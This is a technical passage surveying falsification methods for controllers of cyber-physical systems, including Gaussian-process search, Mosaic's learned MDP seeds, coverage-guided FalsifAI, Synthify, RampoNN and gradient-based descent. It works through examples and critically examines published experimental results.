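This method found violations in 33 of 37 test problems, and on 32 of them it succeeded in all ten attempts. A variant that trains a neural network to imitate the system solved only 14, partly because it can handle only requirements to avoid a set of unsafe states. The boxes can contain many violations. For an aircraft that must not hit the ground, the tree method took 400 simulations to find one violation and only 500 to find fifty.

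Because a leaf's prediction is an average, it can be negative only if the random simulations had already hit a violation before FlexiFal fitted the tree. On some of the 37 problems, this happens quickly. About 9% of random runs violate the requirement to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, so random sampling needs about 11 simulations on average to find a violation. The tree helps to find more failures near a known one, and it can point to a promising box when no failure is known. But on the hardest navigation problem, where only about 0.003% of random runs fail, generating the initial data by random sampling took 133 of the 148 seconds.

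One of the four unsolved problems was the 120 speed limit over 20 seconds. Full throttle exceeds that limit by only about 0.2, so the failures probably occupy a small corner of the box the tree selects, and random draws from the box miss it. A search that begins with extreme values would try full throttle almost immediately. Kundu and colleagues also chose the amount of initial data and the number of runs per box by trial and error for each problem, which took extra simulations, as DiffTilt's pilot runs did.

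### Predicting robustness with a Gaussian process

A decision tree gives every input in a leaf the same prediction, with no estimate of how wrong that prediction might be. A Gaussian process predicts a bell curve of plausible robustness values for each input. The centre of the curve, the mean μ, is the best estimate, and the standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty. A Bayesian optimiser uses such predictions to choose its next simulation.

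Before the first simulation, the model predicts the same mean m and deviation s everywhere. It assumes that inputs close to each other have similar robustness, and a common choice for the correlation between two inputs at distance d is

r = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. After one simulation with robustness y, the prediction at distance d becomes

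μ = m + r(y − m)
σ = s√(1 − r²)

Close to the simulated input, r is nearly 1, so the mean is close to y and the uncertainty is small. Far away, r is nearly 0, so the mean and uncertainty are almost the same as before the simulation. With many simulations, the formulas use matrices, but the principle is the same.

In a search over a single throttle value with m = 1.0, s = 0.8 and ℓ = 20, a simulation at throttle 20 gives a robustness of 0.496. At 22.5, the correlation with that simulated point is 0.992, so the model predicts a mean of 0.5 with a deviation of 0.1. At 100, the correlation is practically zero, so the prediction remains 1.0 with a deviation of 0.8.

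If the bell curves are right, the probability that an input violates the requirement is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. At 22.5, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so the probability is about 0.0000003. At 100, zero is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability is about 0.11. The next simulation should therefore test 100, even though the predicted robustness there is twice as high as at 22.5.

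Expected improvement is another way to rank the candidates. It asks by how much a simulation would lower the best robustness so far, b, on average, counting any result above b as zero improvement:

EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σg(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ

Here g(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first term rewards a low mean and the second rewards uncertainty. A lower confidence bound, such as μ − 2σ, combines mean and uncertainty more simply.

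| Score | Throttle 22.5 | Throttle 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of negative robustness | 0.0000003 | 0.11 |
| Expected improvement on b = 0.496 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Lower confidence bound, μ − 2σ | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Throttle 100 ranks first on all three scores, but the scores don't always agree. Suppose the two predictions were the same but the best robustness so far were 0.8. The expected improvement would be 0.30 for the candidate with mean 0.5 and 0.23 for the other. The first candidate would almost certainly have a robustness below 0.8, but it would almost certainly not falsify the requirement. Expected improvement suits a search for the lowest possible value, whereas falsification only needs a value below zero.

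In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues compared several such rules, including one they adapted to put more weight on failures. On some benchmarks, the choice of rule noticeably changed the number of simulations needed.

The model has trouble where robustness is flat or changes abruptly. If the first 50 simulations all return the same value, a Gaussian process gives no basis for choosing one unexplored input over another, and it may predict with high confidence that the function is flat everywhere. In the fourth-gear example, the model can't use the raw scores because they are infinite until the car reaches that gear. Replacing infinity with a large number creates a plateau that ends in a sudden drop, and a model that assumes smooth changes will give inaccurate predictions for inputs on both sides of the drop.

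High dimension is the other difficulty. Suppose a candidate differs from a simulated input by one length scale in every control point. The correlation between them is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, with one control point, 0.007 with ten, and 0.000000002 with forty. Unless most control points hardly matter, almost every candidate in a forty-dimensional space is so far from all the simulations that the model's prediction reverts to its initial guess. Ramezani and colleagues put the limit for one standard version of the method at about ten dimensions.

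There are several ways around this limit, each with a drawback. One is to search a randomly chosen space of lower dimension and translate its points back into full inputs. Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions that space needs, and points that land outside the allowed range are moved to its boundary, so the search oversamples the boundary. Another is to fit the model only in a small box around the best input so far, called a trust region, and move or resize the box during the search. Ramezani and colleagues found that this significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. The model can also be less affected by plateaus and cliffs outside the box. But this is mostly a local search, and something else still has to choose where the box starts. Part-X covers the whole space by dividing it into regions and fitting a separate model in each.

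An engineer can also add information to the model about where failures seem likely. Violations often occur at the ends of the input ranges, a pattern that the coarse-first search also exploits. Ramezani and colleagues tested a method that gives these places extra weight at first and can remove that weight if the simulations contradict the assumption. The added information helped most when few simulations were allowed.

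### When one signal hides another

All the methods that use robustness share a problem that better predictions can't fix, because it lies in the score itself. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. These limits appear in two separate requirements that Khandait and colleagues list for the transmission benchmark. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the robustness of the combined requirement is

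min(120 − top speed, 4,750 − top engine speed)

A run with a top speed of 80 and a top engine speed of 4,600 has margins of 40 and 150, so its robustness is 40. The engine has reached 97% of its limit and the car only 67%, but the robustness depends entirely on the car's speed. If another input raises the engine speed to 4,700 without changing the car's speed, the margins are 40 and 50 and the robustness is still 40, even though the engine is closer to its limit. The engine affects the robustness only above 4,710 revolutions. This is the simplest form of the scale problem, in which the signal with the larger units drops out of the minimum.

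One remedy is to divide each margin by its limit. The margins of the first run become 0.33 and 0.03, so the engine's margin now determines the score. This works if the engineer knows suitable divisors, but a limit may be zero or may be a poor guide to how far the signal normally moves. Rescaling also does not remove the trap in the tree-search experiment, where both parts of the requirement concerned speed in the same units.

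When a requirement joins several parts with "and", the engineer can run a separate search for each part, since violating one part violates the whole requirement. Requirements of the form "if A, then B" need more care, because A has to hold while B fails. Some Bayesian methods that Ramezani and colleagues review first use a Gaussian process to find inputs for which A holds, then search among those inputs for ones where B fails.

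ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, handles such choices automatically. It treats the requirement as a tree, with operators such as "and" and "or" at the branches and simple inequalities at the ends. Monte Carlo tree search selects which part of the tree to score numerically. The other parts count only as true or false, so the sizes of their margins can't mask the selected part's score. A numerical optimiser then tries to falsify the selected part, and its result helps the tree search decide which part to try next.

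In the example with two limits, selecting the engine part gives the two runs scores of 150 and 50, so the optimiser can rank the second as better. The tree search in the two-layered method chooses regions of the input space, whereas ForeSee's chooses parts of the requirement and leaves the choice of inputs to the optimiser. ForeSee is therefore most useful for requirements that combine several signals. If the requirement is a single speed limit, its tree search has no parts to choose between, and the search depends on the optimiser alone.

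## Using a learned model of the system to choose seeds

The methods in the previous section learn from pairs of inputs and robustness values. Each simulation also records how the system moved from one state to the next. The Mosaic framework (Xie et al., 2023) uses these records to build a small model of the whole closed loop, including the learned controller. It then uses the model to estimate which runs are likely to become unsafe, and keeps their inputs as seeds for local search.

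A model like this can identify a dangerous situation even in a run that ended without a violation. For example, a cruise-control car might close in quickly on a slower car and barely keep a safe distance. If most recorded runs that passed through a similar situation ended in a violation, the input that produced this run is a promising seed.

### How Mosaic builds the model

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the earlier path makes no difference to these probabilities. A real control system has continuous states, so Mosaic first has to group them:

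1. Simulate 20,000 random inputs and record the system's state at each step, together with its robustness. For a requirement to always keep a safe distance, this is the margin at that moment.
2. Reduce each state to a few numbers by principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces many variables with the few combinations along which the data vary most.
3. Divide the range of each number into intervals. With three numbers and ten intervals each, apparently the settings in the experiments, this gives a grid of 1,000 cells. The cells become the states of the model, and a similar grouping turns inputs into actions.
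4. Count the transitions. If the recorded runs leave a cell 200 times under the same action, going 150 times to one neighbour, 30 times to another and 20 times to a third, the estimated probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.
5. Label a cell unsafe if the lowest robustness recorded in it is below a threshold, and safe otherwise.
6. Split cells whose robustness values vary too much, and rebuild the model.

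The last step matters because a single bad state makes the whole cell unsafe, even if the cell also contains hundreds of good ones. For example, a cell with recorded margins of 6, 5, −1 and −2 has a mean margin of 2 and a variance of 12.5. Mosaic trains a support vector machine to separate the states with negative margins from the others and divides the cell along the resulting boundary. If the separation is perfect, each part has a variance of 0.25, and only one part is unsafe.

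The finished models are small. The one for a cruise controller trained with SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, has 1,507 states and 23,396 transitions, and one for a chemical reactor has 323 states and 2,087 transitions. But the grouping loses information. A car that has just started to brake and one that is about to stop braking may fall in the same cell, so the model predicts the same future for both, although the second is in more danger.

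### Computing the chance of an unsafe state

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a model is to reach a bad state, whereas ordinary model checking determines only whether it can ever reach one. Mosaic checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within the next 10 steps is above 80%.

The calculation works backwards from the unsafe cells. Let vₙ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within n steps from cell s. If s is itself unsafe, the value is 1. For any other cell, v₀(s) = 0, and

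vₙ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next cells s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of moving there under action a.

For example, suppose that at each step the system stays in its present cell with probability 0.8 and moves to an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. The probability that it has reached the unsafe cell is 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten, so the answer to the query is yes. If the probability of moving were 0.1 per step, the total after ten steps would be 0.65 and the answer would be no. In this example, the answer changes at about 0.15 per step.

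The query treats the estimated probabilities as exact. If the training runs left a cell only five times, and one of those transitions led to an unsafe cell, the estimate is 20% and the query succeeds, even though the true probability could easily be 10%.

Mosaic applies the query to the state a simulation has reached at second 5. The cruise-control runs last 50 seconds, so the model evaluates each input from an early point in its run. Each query takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with an average of 36 seconds for a simulation, so the queries add almost no time.

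### How flagged inputs become seeds

Mosaic starts with a queue of random inputs. It takes the first one and improves it by hill climbing, a local search for small changes that lower robustness. After a fixed number of simulations, it takes the next input from the front of the queue and repeats the search.

Suppose the queue holds three inputs, A, B and C. Mosaic simulates A, which has a robustness of 6, and the query does not return "unsafe". Hill climbing then tries A₁, which has a robustness of 5 and the same query result, followed by A₂, which has a robustness of 3. The query returns "unsafe" for A₂, so Mosaic adds it to the back of the queue. When the local search from A has used up its simulations, the queue is B, C, A₂, and the next search starts from B. If any simulated input has negative robustness, Mosaic returns it and stops.

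The queue order keeps the search from spending its whole budget near A, because Mosaic processes both B and C before it returns to A₂. The inputs that local search produces also go through the query, so a seed can be the result of several earlier local searches.

Mosaic simulates every candidate before it queries the model, and the query needs a state from that simulation. The model therefore can't save Mosaic from simulating poor candidates. Mosaic can use it only to choose which candidates to return to, much like the filter in the earlier formula, which also applies after the seed has been simulated. Stopping a 50-second simulation at second 5 when the query returns no warning would save nine-tenths of the run, but hill climbing would then lack the robustness value it needs to choose its next step.

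### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested nine learned controllers. Five drive the cruise-control car. Three of these were trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms DDPG, SAC and TD3, and the other two are networks trained by supervised learning. Two more supervised networks control fuel injection in an engine, and two reinforcement-learning controllers run a reactor.

The cruise-control car must keep a safe distance, which grows with its speed, for 50 seconds. A second, weaker requirement allows it to come too close if it restores the distance within 5 seconds. Similarly, one requirement for the engine is that its air-to-fuel ratio stay within 10% of the reference value, and a weaker one allows it to leave that range if it recovers within 1.5 seconds. The reactor's only requirement limits the concentration error between seconds 27 and 30. Together these make 16 problems.

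Each method had 30 trials per problem. The baselines were uniform random sampling, the Breach toolbox running CMA-ES, and a variant of Mosaic that fills its queue with random inputs instead of using the model. The variant is the most informative comparison because it keeps Mosaic's hill climbing and queue. The table shows how many trials succeeded on the cruise-control problems and on the stricter fuel requirement.

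| Problem | Random sampling | Breach | Mosaic, random seeds | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Distance, SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Distance, TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Distance, network 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Distance, network 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Recovery, DDPG | 0 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Recovery, SAC | 0 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Recovery, TD3 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Recovery, network 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
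| Recovery, network 2 | 0 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| Fuel ratio, network 1 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Fuel ratio, network 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Over these twelve problems, Mosaic succeeded in 171 of 360 trials, the variant with random seeds in 141, Breach in 99 and random sampling in 38. Hill climbing from a queue of random inputs therefore accounts for 42 of Mosaic's 72 additional successes over Breach, and using the model to choose seeds accounts for the other 30.

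The model's effect varied by problem. On the distance requirement with the TD3 controller, it doubled the number of successes from 11 to 22. On the fuel ratio with the first network, it reduced them from 19 to 12. Xie and colleagues suggest that in such cases Mosaic spends more time on suspicious regions and random exploration happens to do better. This could occur if the model keeps steering the search to near misses that hill climbing can't turn into violations, though the experiment doesn't test this.

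By the paper's count, Mosaic performed best on 13 of the 16 problems and had a strictly higher success rate than every other method on nine. Mixed rankings are not unusual in this field. Song and colleagues compared four existing falsification algorithms and related their results to the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no optimiser is best on all problems).

### Problems with the published numbers

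Random sampling beat Breach in some of Xie and colleagues' experiments. On the reactor with the DDPG controller, random sampling succeeded in all 30 trials and Breach in 18. Random sampling also beat Breach by 5 to 0 on the distance requirement with the first cruise-control network and by 8 to 6 on the fuel ratio with the second fuel-control network. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, repeated on the project website's page *rq3 falsification*, that random sampling is the worst of the four methods and outperforms none of the others.

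A more serious problem is that some results appear twice. The variant's successful searches on the distance requirement with DDPG took an average of 560.4 seconds and 90.6 simulations. Mosaic's successful searches on the recovery requirement with DDPG have the same averages, and both cells report nine successes. Averages of 307.6 seconds and 87.2 simulations also appear twice, with 11 successes each time, as do averages of 248.5 seconds and 67.8 simulations, with 15 successes in one cell and 16 in the other. This looks like a copying error, but the table doesn't show which cells are right.

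The repeated entries affect all six cruise-control problems with reinforcement-learning controllers. One of them is the 11 in the comparison of 22 successes with 11, the strongest single result in favour of the model. Without those six problems, Mosaic has 94 successes in 180 trials and the variant has 85. That difference is about one standard deviation, so chance could easily produce it. Both still do much better than Breach, which has 38.

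In the cruise-control problem, the car can fail to restore a safe distance only if it has already come too close, so any input that violates the recovery requirement also violates the distance requirement. The distance requirement should therefore be easier to violate, but with DDPG, Breach violated it in no trials and the recovery requirement in eight. With the second network, the counts were 4 and 21. Breach would have found more violations of the distance requirement by searching for violations of the recovery requirement.

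The recovery requirement's robustness ignores brief dips in the distance, and this smoother score may have guided CMA-ES better, which could explain the gap. But the gap is so large that a difference in set-up, or another error in the table, also seems possible.

### The uncounted cost of building the model

The simulation counts for Mosaic cover only the search. Its successful trials averaged between 47 and 109 simulations, depending on which of the twelve problems was tested, but building each model took 20,000. One cruise-control model was used for 30 trials on each of two requirements. Even spread over all 60 trials, its training simulations add 333 per trial, several times as many as a successful search used.

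Spreading Mosaic's 20,000 training simulations over 60 trials is also generous, because an engineer who wants to falsify a controller doesn't run that many trials. In the earlier example, a filter stopped being worthwhile when its training took more than about 4,600 simulations, and Mosaic uses more than four times as many. At the 7.7 seconds per simulation that Xie and colleagues measured for the DDPG cruise controller, 20,000 simulations would take about 43 hours on one machine.

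Many of those runs had probably already violated the requirement. Random sampling took 23.8 simulations on average to falsify the reactor with DDPG, so about 4.2% of random inputs fail. The 20,000 training inputs were drawn in the same way and would have included about 840 failures. Checking the requirement during data collection would have found a failure within the first few dozen simulations.

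For harder problems, the estimate depends on the limit on simulations per trial. Breach's successful trials on one fuel-control problem averaged 212.5 simulations, so the limit there must have been at least 213. Random sampling succeeded in 8 of 30 trials on the fuel ratio with the second network. If each trial allowed 213 simulations, about 0.15% of random inputs fail, and the training data would have contained about 29 failures. If each trial allowed 500, it would have contained about 12.

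Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the training data for one of the cruise controllers contained many more failing runs. Xie and colleagues simulated the first cruise-control network on 100 random signals and found it at a safe distance in only 51% of time steps. Even if every failing run was unsafe from start to finish, at least 49% of the runs must have failed to produce that many unsafe steps. At that rate, the training data held at least 9,800 failing runs, and random sampling should need about two simulations to find one. In the falsification experiment, however, random sampling succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials with this network, after 83 simulations on average. Either the two experiments used different input ranges or definitions of a safe distance, or one set of numbers is wrong.

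The method is also inherently weak at finding rare failures. A cell becomes unsafe only if a training run has passed through it with robustness below the threshold. With a threshold of zero, if no training run has violated a requirement that must hold at every moment, there are no unsafe cells and the query never gives a warning. A positive threshold lets near misses count as well, but the model then directs the search towards them, and they may not be close to real failures.

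Building a model makes more sense when a team already has thousands of recorded runs left over from development, or when it can use the same model to check many related requirements. The recovery requirement is a good candidate for sharing a model with the distance requirement, since each of its violations must first pass through a state that is unsafe under the distance requirement. But the model includes the controller's behaviour, so retraining the controller makes the transition probabilities out of date.

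### What label accuracy leaves out

Xie and colleagues checked their models on 1,000 new random runs per system and counted how often a cell's label matched the actual state. The average match rate was 86.0% for cruise control, 99.91% for the reactor and 99.99% for fuel control. They conclude that the models capture the labels precisely.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the models find failures. If only 1 in 1,000 states is unsafe, a model that labels every cell safe is 99.9% accurate but misses every unsafe state. Seed selection depends on the share of promising inputs that the query flags and the share of unpromising inputs that it flags, and the paper reports neither.

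Models with higher label accuracy didn't always give better falsification results either. The fuel-control models had almost perfect label accuracy, yet on one of those problems Mosaic did worse than its variant with random seeds. The model seemed to help most on the TD3 cruise controller, where its label accuracy was only 83.3%.

Mosaic can also monitor a running system, and this use gives some indirect evidence of false alarms. It repeats the query every five seconds and hands control to a conventional controller when the answer is "unsafe". With the first cruise-control network, this raised the share of time steps at a safe distance from 51% to 97.5%, but lowered the share in which the car drove close to the chosen speed from 91% to 63.6%. The conventional controller alone had 97.4% and 64.8% on the same two measures, so the combined system behaved almost as if the network were never in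 control.

The query may therefore have warned nearly all the time. Many of the warnings were justified, since this network was unsafe in about half of all time steps. But if the query flags nearly every state, the flagged inputs are hardly better seeds than random ones.

### Seeds that make the network behave differently

FalsifAI, published by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues in 2022, needs no model built in advance. It monitors the network's internal behavior while the system runs and prioritizes inputs that produce new behavior. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes it as the first falsification method for neural-network controllers to use coverage in this way.

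Coverage comes from software testing, where it measures how much of a program the tests have run. For a neural network, it can measure which neurons have become active. FalsifAI's criteria also consider time, because a controller makes a long series of decisions and a neuron's activity at one moment reveals little about a run. For example, a criterion might count a neuron as covered only after it has stayed active for two seconds. If earlier runs activated that neuron only in short bursts, a run that keeps it active for two seconds increases coverage, even if the run's robustness is no lower than before.

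The search has two loops and a first-in-first-out queue, like Mosaic's. The inner loop starts from a seed and looks for neighbouring signals with lower robustness. When an input doesn't violate the requirement but increases coverage, it goes into the queue for the outer loop to use later. The search thus uses coverage to choose seeds, where Mosaic uses the MDP.

This saves the 20,000 training runs, since the measurements come from simulations that the search needs anyway. However, it requires access to the network's neurons, which a tester with only a compiled controller doesn't have. Coverage also favours inputs that produce new behaviour, even though that behaviour may be harmless. For example, a cruise-control network may respond in a new way while the lead car is far ahead, and that input would take up a place in the queue. The argument for coverage is strongest when robustness is flat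 and provides no guidance.

### A simpler program in place of the network

In Synthify, Shi and colleagues automatically construct a program that imitates the neural network controller and replaces it during falsification. The controller has to compute a new command at every step of every simulation, and a short program can do this much faster than a large network. The program imitates only the controller, so the search must still determine how the plant responds.

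The proxy may act differently from the network, particularly in situations that were rare in the data used to build the proxy. A learned controller is also likely to fail in those situations. An input that makes the proxy fail therefore has to be run with the real network before it counts as a falsifying input, and the network may also fail on inputs that the proxy handles correctly.

Synthify's other main idea is to target one part at a time when a requirement joins several parts with "and". It picks the part by an ε-greedy rule, which chooses at random with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses the part that currently seems most promising. With ε = 0.1 and four parts, the most promising part is chosen about 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. Targeting one part at a time prevents one signal from hiding another in the combined score, and the random choices keep the search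 from abandoning any part completely.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification toolbox, on eight control systems. With the same budget of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average. It found a single violation 12.8 times faster and 7.8 times as many violations in the same time. Its violations also covered 137.7% more of the separate parts of the requirements.

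These averages combine the effects of the proxy and the ε-greedy choice. The proxy should mainly improve speed, while the wider range of violations probably comes more from choosing different parts of the requirement. A method can run as many simulations as its rival and still finish sooner because each one takes less time. A faster controller saves the most time when the network takes up a large share of the computing time, and little when simulating the plant takes up most of it.

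### Rejecting inputs before simulating them

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) comes closest to the ideal filter, which rejects a candidate without simulating it. It looks for faults in control code that can cause physical harm, which the paper calls kinetic vulnerabilities. The method takes the code, a model of the physical system and a requirement in STL, then trains a neural network to approximate how the physical system behaves.

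Reachability analysis computes bounds on this network's possible outputs over a whole range of inputs. If even the worst output within those bounds satisfies the requirement, RampoNN can discard the range. It ranks the remaining ranges by their potential to violate the requirement, and the search starts with the highest-ranked ones.

How much it can discard depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose a network predicts that the safety margin for an input x between 0 and 1 is

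0.6 − x + x²

The simplest way to bound the margin is to bound each term separately. The term −x lies between −1 and 0 and x² lies between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −0.4 and 1.6. The lower limit is negative, so this calculation can't rule out a violation. The true minimum is 0.35, at x = 0.5. The calculated limit is lower because it combines the value of −x at x = 1 with the value of x² at x = 0.

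RampoNN uses networks built from Bernstein polynomials, which allow tighter limits. In Bernstein form, the same margin is a weighted average of three fixed numbers, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6. The weights change with x but are never negative and always add to 1. The average therefore can't fall below 0.1, so RampoNN could discard the whole range without a simulation. Loose limits on one layer make the next layer's limits looser still, so the advantage of the Bernstein form grows with the number of layers. Tsujio and colleagues report limits that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of standard methods.

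They also report that RampoNN speeds up the search for vulnerabilities by up to 98.27%. If that means a reduction in time, the search is about 58 times faster in the best case, but the typical gain may be much smaller.

The result applies only indirectly to learned controllers, because the neural network in RampoNN represents the plant and the controller is ordinary code. Applying the same idea to a learned controller would require limits on the controller network as well, and errors would build up as the two networks exchange outputs over many steps. The guarantee also covers only the network's approximation of the plant. If the predicted margin can be off by 0.2, a lower limit of 0.1 isn't enough to discard an input, and RampoNN would have to keep the whole range in the example for simulation.

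## How the local stage refines a candidate

The amount of computation a local search needs depends mainly on how many simulations it takes to find a change to the input that lowers robustness. A black-box search finds such changes by trial and error, whereas a grey-box search can find a change to the whole input signal from a single simulation, provided that small changes to the input have small and smooth effects on the simulated behavior.

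### Hill climbing on robustness values

Hill climbing, the local search in Mosaic, keeps a small change to the input if the change lowers robustness. Deshmukh and colleagues run hill climbing on a grid, where each control point can take only certain values. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ by one grid step at one control point.

An input for the chain of five cars has forty control points and up to 80 neighbours, because each value can go up or down. Simulating every neighbour at each step would use up the competition's 1,500 simulations in 18 steps, so the search simulates a random handful and moves to the best. If 10 of the 80 neighbours have lower robustness, a sample of eight contains at least one about 67% of the time. The search also keeps a list of the inputs it has simulated, to avoid repeating simulations. It occasionally accepts a worse input, and it restarts elsewhere when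 it can't find a better one.

Each of these steps changes only one control point. A search that estimates the slope by nudging each control point in turn can then change all of them at once, but each estimate takes k + 1 simulations for k control points. For future work, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest simultaneous perturbation, which nudges all the control points together, each up or down at random, and takes three simulations per estimate regardless of the number of control points.

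The estimate that needs less computation is noisy. Suppose that raising one control point by a unit lowers robustness by 0.3, and raising another lowers it by 0.1. If the method moves both in the same direction, it measures a combined slope of −0.4 and assigns that value to each point. If it raises one and lowers the other, it assigns −0.2 to the first point and +0.2 to the second. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct slopes, −0.3 and −0.1, but each estimate alone is wrong. With forty control points the errors are usually larger, so the search needs more steps.

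Hill climbing also depends on having enough control points. In one of Deshmukh and colleagues' models, a failure occurs only if a signal falls at a certain rate within a short time window. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo found no violation in 2,000 simulations with two or four control points, but with eight it found one after 17. Deshmukh and colleagues' tool started with two control points, added more whenever the search stalled, and found a violation after 206 simulations.

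### Working backward from the nearest violation

The grey-box method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos uses one simulation of the candidate to find a direction for changing the whole input signal. It first finds the critical time t\*, the moment that determines the candidate's robustness, and z\*, the violating point closest to the state at that moment. For example, if the speed limit is 60 and the candidate's top speed is 58, t\* is the moment of top speed and z\* is 60. S-TaLiRo computes t\* and z\* along with the robustness.

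The method then tries to reduce half the squared distance between the two points:

J = ½‖x(t\*) − z\*‖²

Here x(t\*) is the plant's state at the critical time. J is smooth even though robustness isn't. For a requirement to stay out of an unsafe set, robustness is the shortest distance between the run and that set. It can't exceed the distance to z\* at time t\*, so any new run that reduces this distance also lowers robustness. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) prove this in *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*. They also extend the idea to other temporal requirements, for which they say that reducing the distance usually lowers robustness and doesn't raise it.

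Small changes δx(0) to the initial state and δw(t) to the input cause a change δx(t) in the state. It approximately follows

δẋ = A(t)δx + B(t)δw

The matrix A(t) describes how the state's rate of change depends on the state, and B(t) how it depends on the input. The method interpolates both matrices between the moments at which Simulink linearises the run.

To find out how a change at each moment affects J, the method computes a co-state λ(t). It has one number for each state variable, which gives the rise in J per unit of change in that variable at time t. At the critical time,

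λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\*

and the method solves

λ̇ = −A(t)ᵀλ

backward from t\* to the start of the run, where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Yaghoubi and Fainekos derive this equation with Lagrange multipliers, but the product rule also shows why it works. In the derivative of λᵀδx, the two terms containing A cancel, which leaves λᵀBδw. Integrating over the run gives the total change in J:

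δJ = λ(0)ᵀδx(0) + ∫ λ(t)ᵀB(t)δw(t) dt

with the integral running from 0 to t\*. Both terms are negative or zero if the method chooses

δx(0) = −λ(0) and δw(t) = −B(t)ᵀλ(t)

The local stage multiplies these changes by a step size h, clips the resulting input to the allowed range, and simulates it. If robustness fell, the method increases h by a constant factor. Otherwise it shrinks h and tries again in the same direction.

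If the network is recurrent, x also includes the values of its internal memory. The requirement concerns only the plant, so the memory entries of λ are zero at the critical time. They can be non-zero earlier in the run because the memory influences later commands.

| Way of choosing a step | Simulations, 10 control points | Simulations, 40 control points |
|---|---|---|
| Try every neighbour | 20 | 80 |
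| Nudge each control point | 11 | 41 |
| Nudge all of them together | 3 | 3 |
| Co-state from linearisations | 1 | 1 |

The last row leaves out the time needed to compute the linearisations. According to Yaghoubi and Fainekos's analysis, this time grows in proportion to the number of ordinary network layers. The size of the matrices grows with the square of the number of states, including memory values.

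### One step on a small system

An example is a plant with a single state and the equation ẋ = −x + w, so A = −1 and B = 1. The requirement is that x stay at or below 0.8 for one second. The initial state may lie between 0 and 0.2, and the input w between 0 and 1.5.

With x(0) = 0 and w = 1 throughout, the state rises to 0.632 after one second. The robustness is 0.168, t\* is 1 and z\* is 0.8. The co-state at the end is 0.632 − 0.8 = −0.168. Because A = −1, the backward equation is λ̇ = λ, and its solution is

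λ(t) = −0.168e^(t−1)

At the start of the run, λ is −0.062, so the method raises the initial state by 0.062h. It also raises the input, by an amount that grows from 0.062h at the start to 0.168h at the end. Later changes are larger because the effect of earlier inputs on the plant gradually fades.

With h = 1, the new run peaks at 0.727 and its robustness is 0.073. With h = 2, the peak is 0.823 and the robustness is −0.023, so one step falsifies the requirement. Both predictions are exact because the plant is linear. On a nonlinear plant, a long step may produce a run quite different from the one the linearisations predict.

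Descent also works with control points, though it doesn't require them. If the input may change only at the half-second mark, the method can average δw over each half. With h = 1, this raises the input by 0.080 in the first half and 0.132 in the second.

The example also shows a weakness of J, which is smallest exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement. λ and the steps shrink as the run approaches z\*. With h fixed at 1, each step leaves 43% of the remaining distance, so the robustness is still 0.0002 after eight steps. A growing step size can carry the search across the boundary, unless a stopping rule ends it first. Another remedy would be to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.85 in the example, the search reaches a violation in two steps at h = 1.

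### The steam-condenser experiment

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a steam condenser with five state variables. Its controller is a recurrent network with six memory values, trained to imitate a conventional controller. The input is the steam flow rate, which may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. The requirement, taken from the competition, is that the pressure stay between 87 and 87.5. The highest possible robustness is therefore 0.25, in the middle of that range.

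Descent alone came close to a violation but didn't find one. It lowered robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 when started from a constant flow of 4, from 0.241 to 0.0003 when started from 3.99, and from 0.171 to 0.0002 when started from 4.01. The three searches may have ended in the same local minimum, where robustness is just above zero. They may also have slowed down near the boundary, as in the small example.

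Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined descent with uniform random sampling and with simulated annealing, starting descent only after the sampler had stopped making progress. They ran each method 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run.

| | Random | Annealing | Random + descent | Annealing + descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean lowest robustness | 0.084 | 0.050 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
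| Mean simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Mean time in seconds | over 60 | over 60 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

Chance can't explain a difference of 50 to 0. Random sampling alone used about 30,000 simulations over its 50 runs. If those simulations were independent, probably fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the signals it could draw are falsifying inputs.

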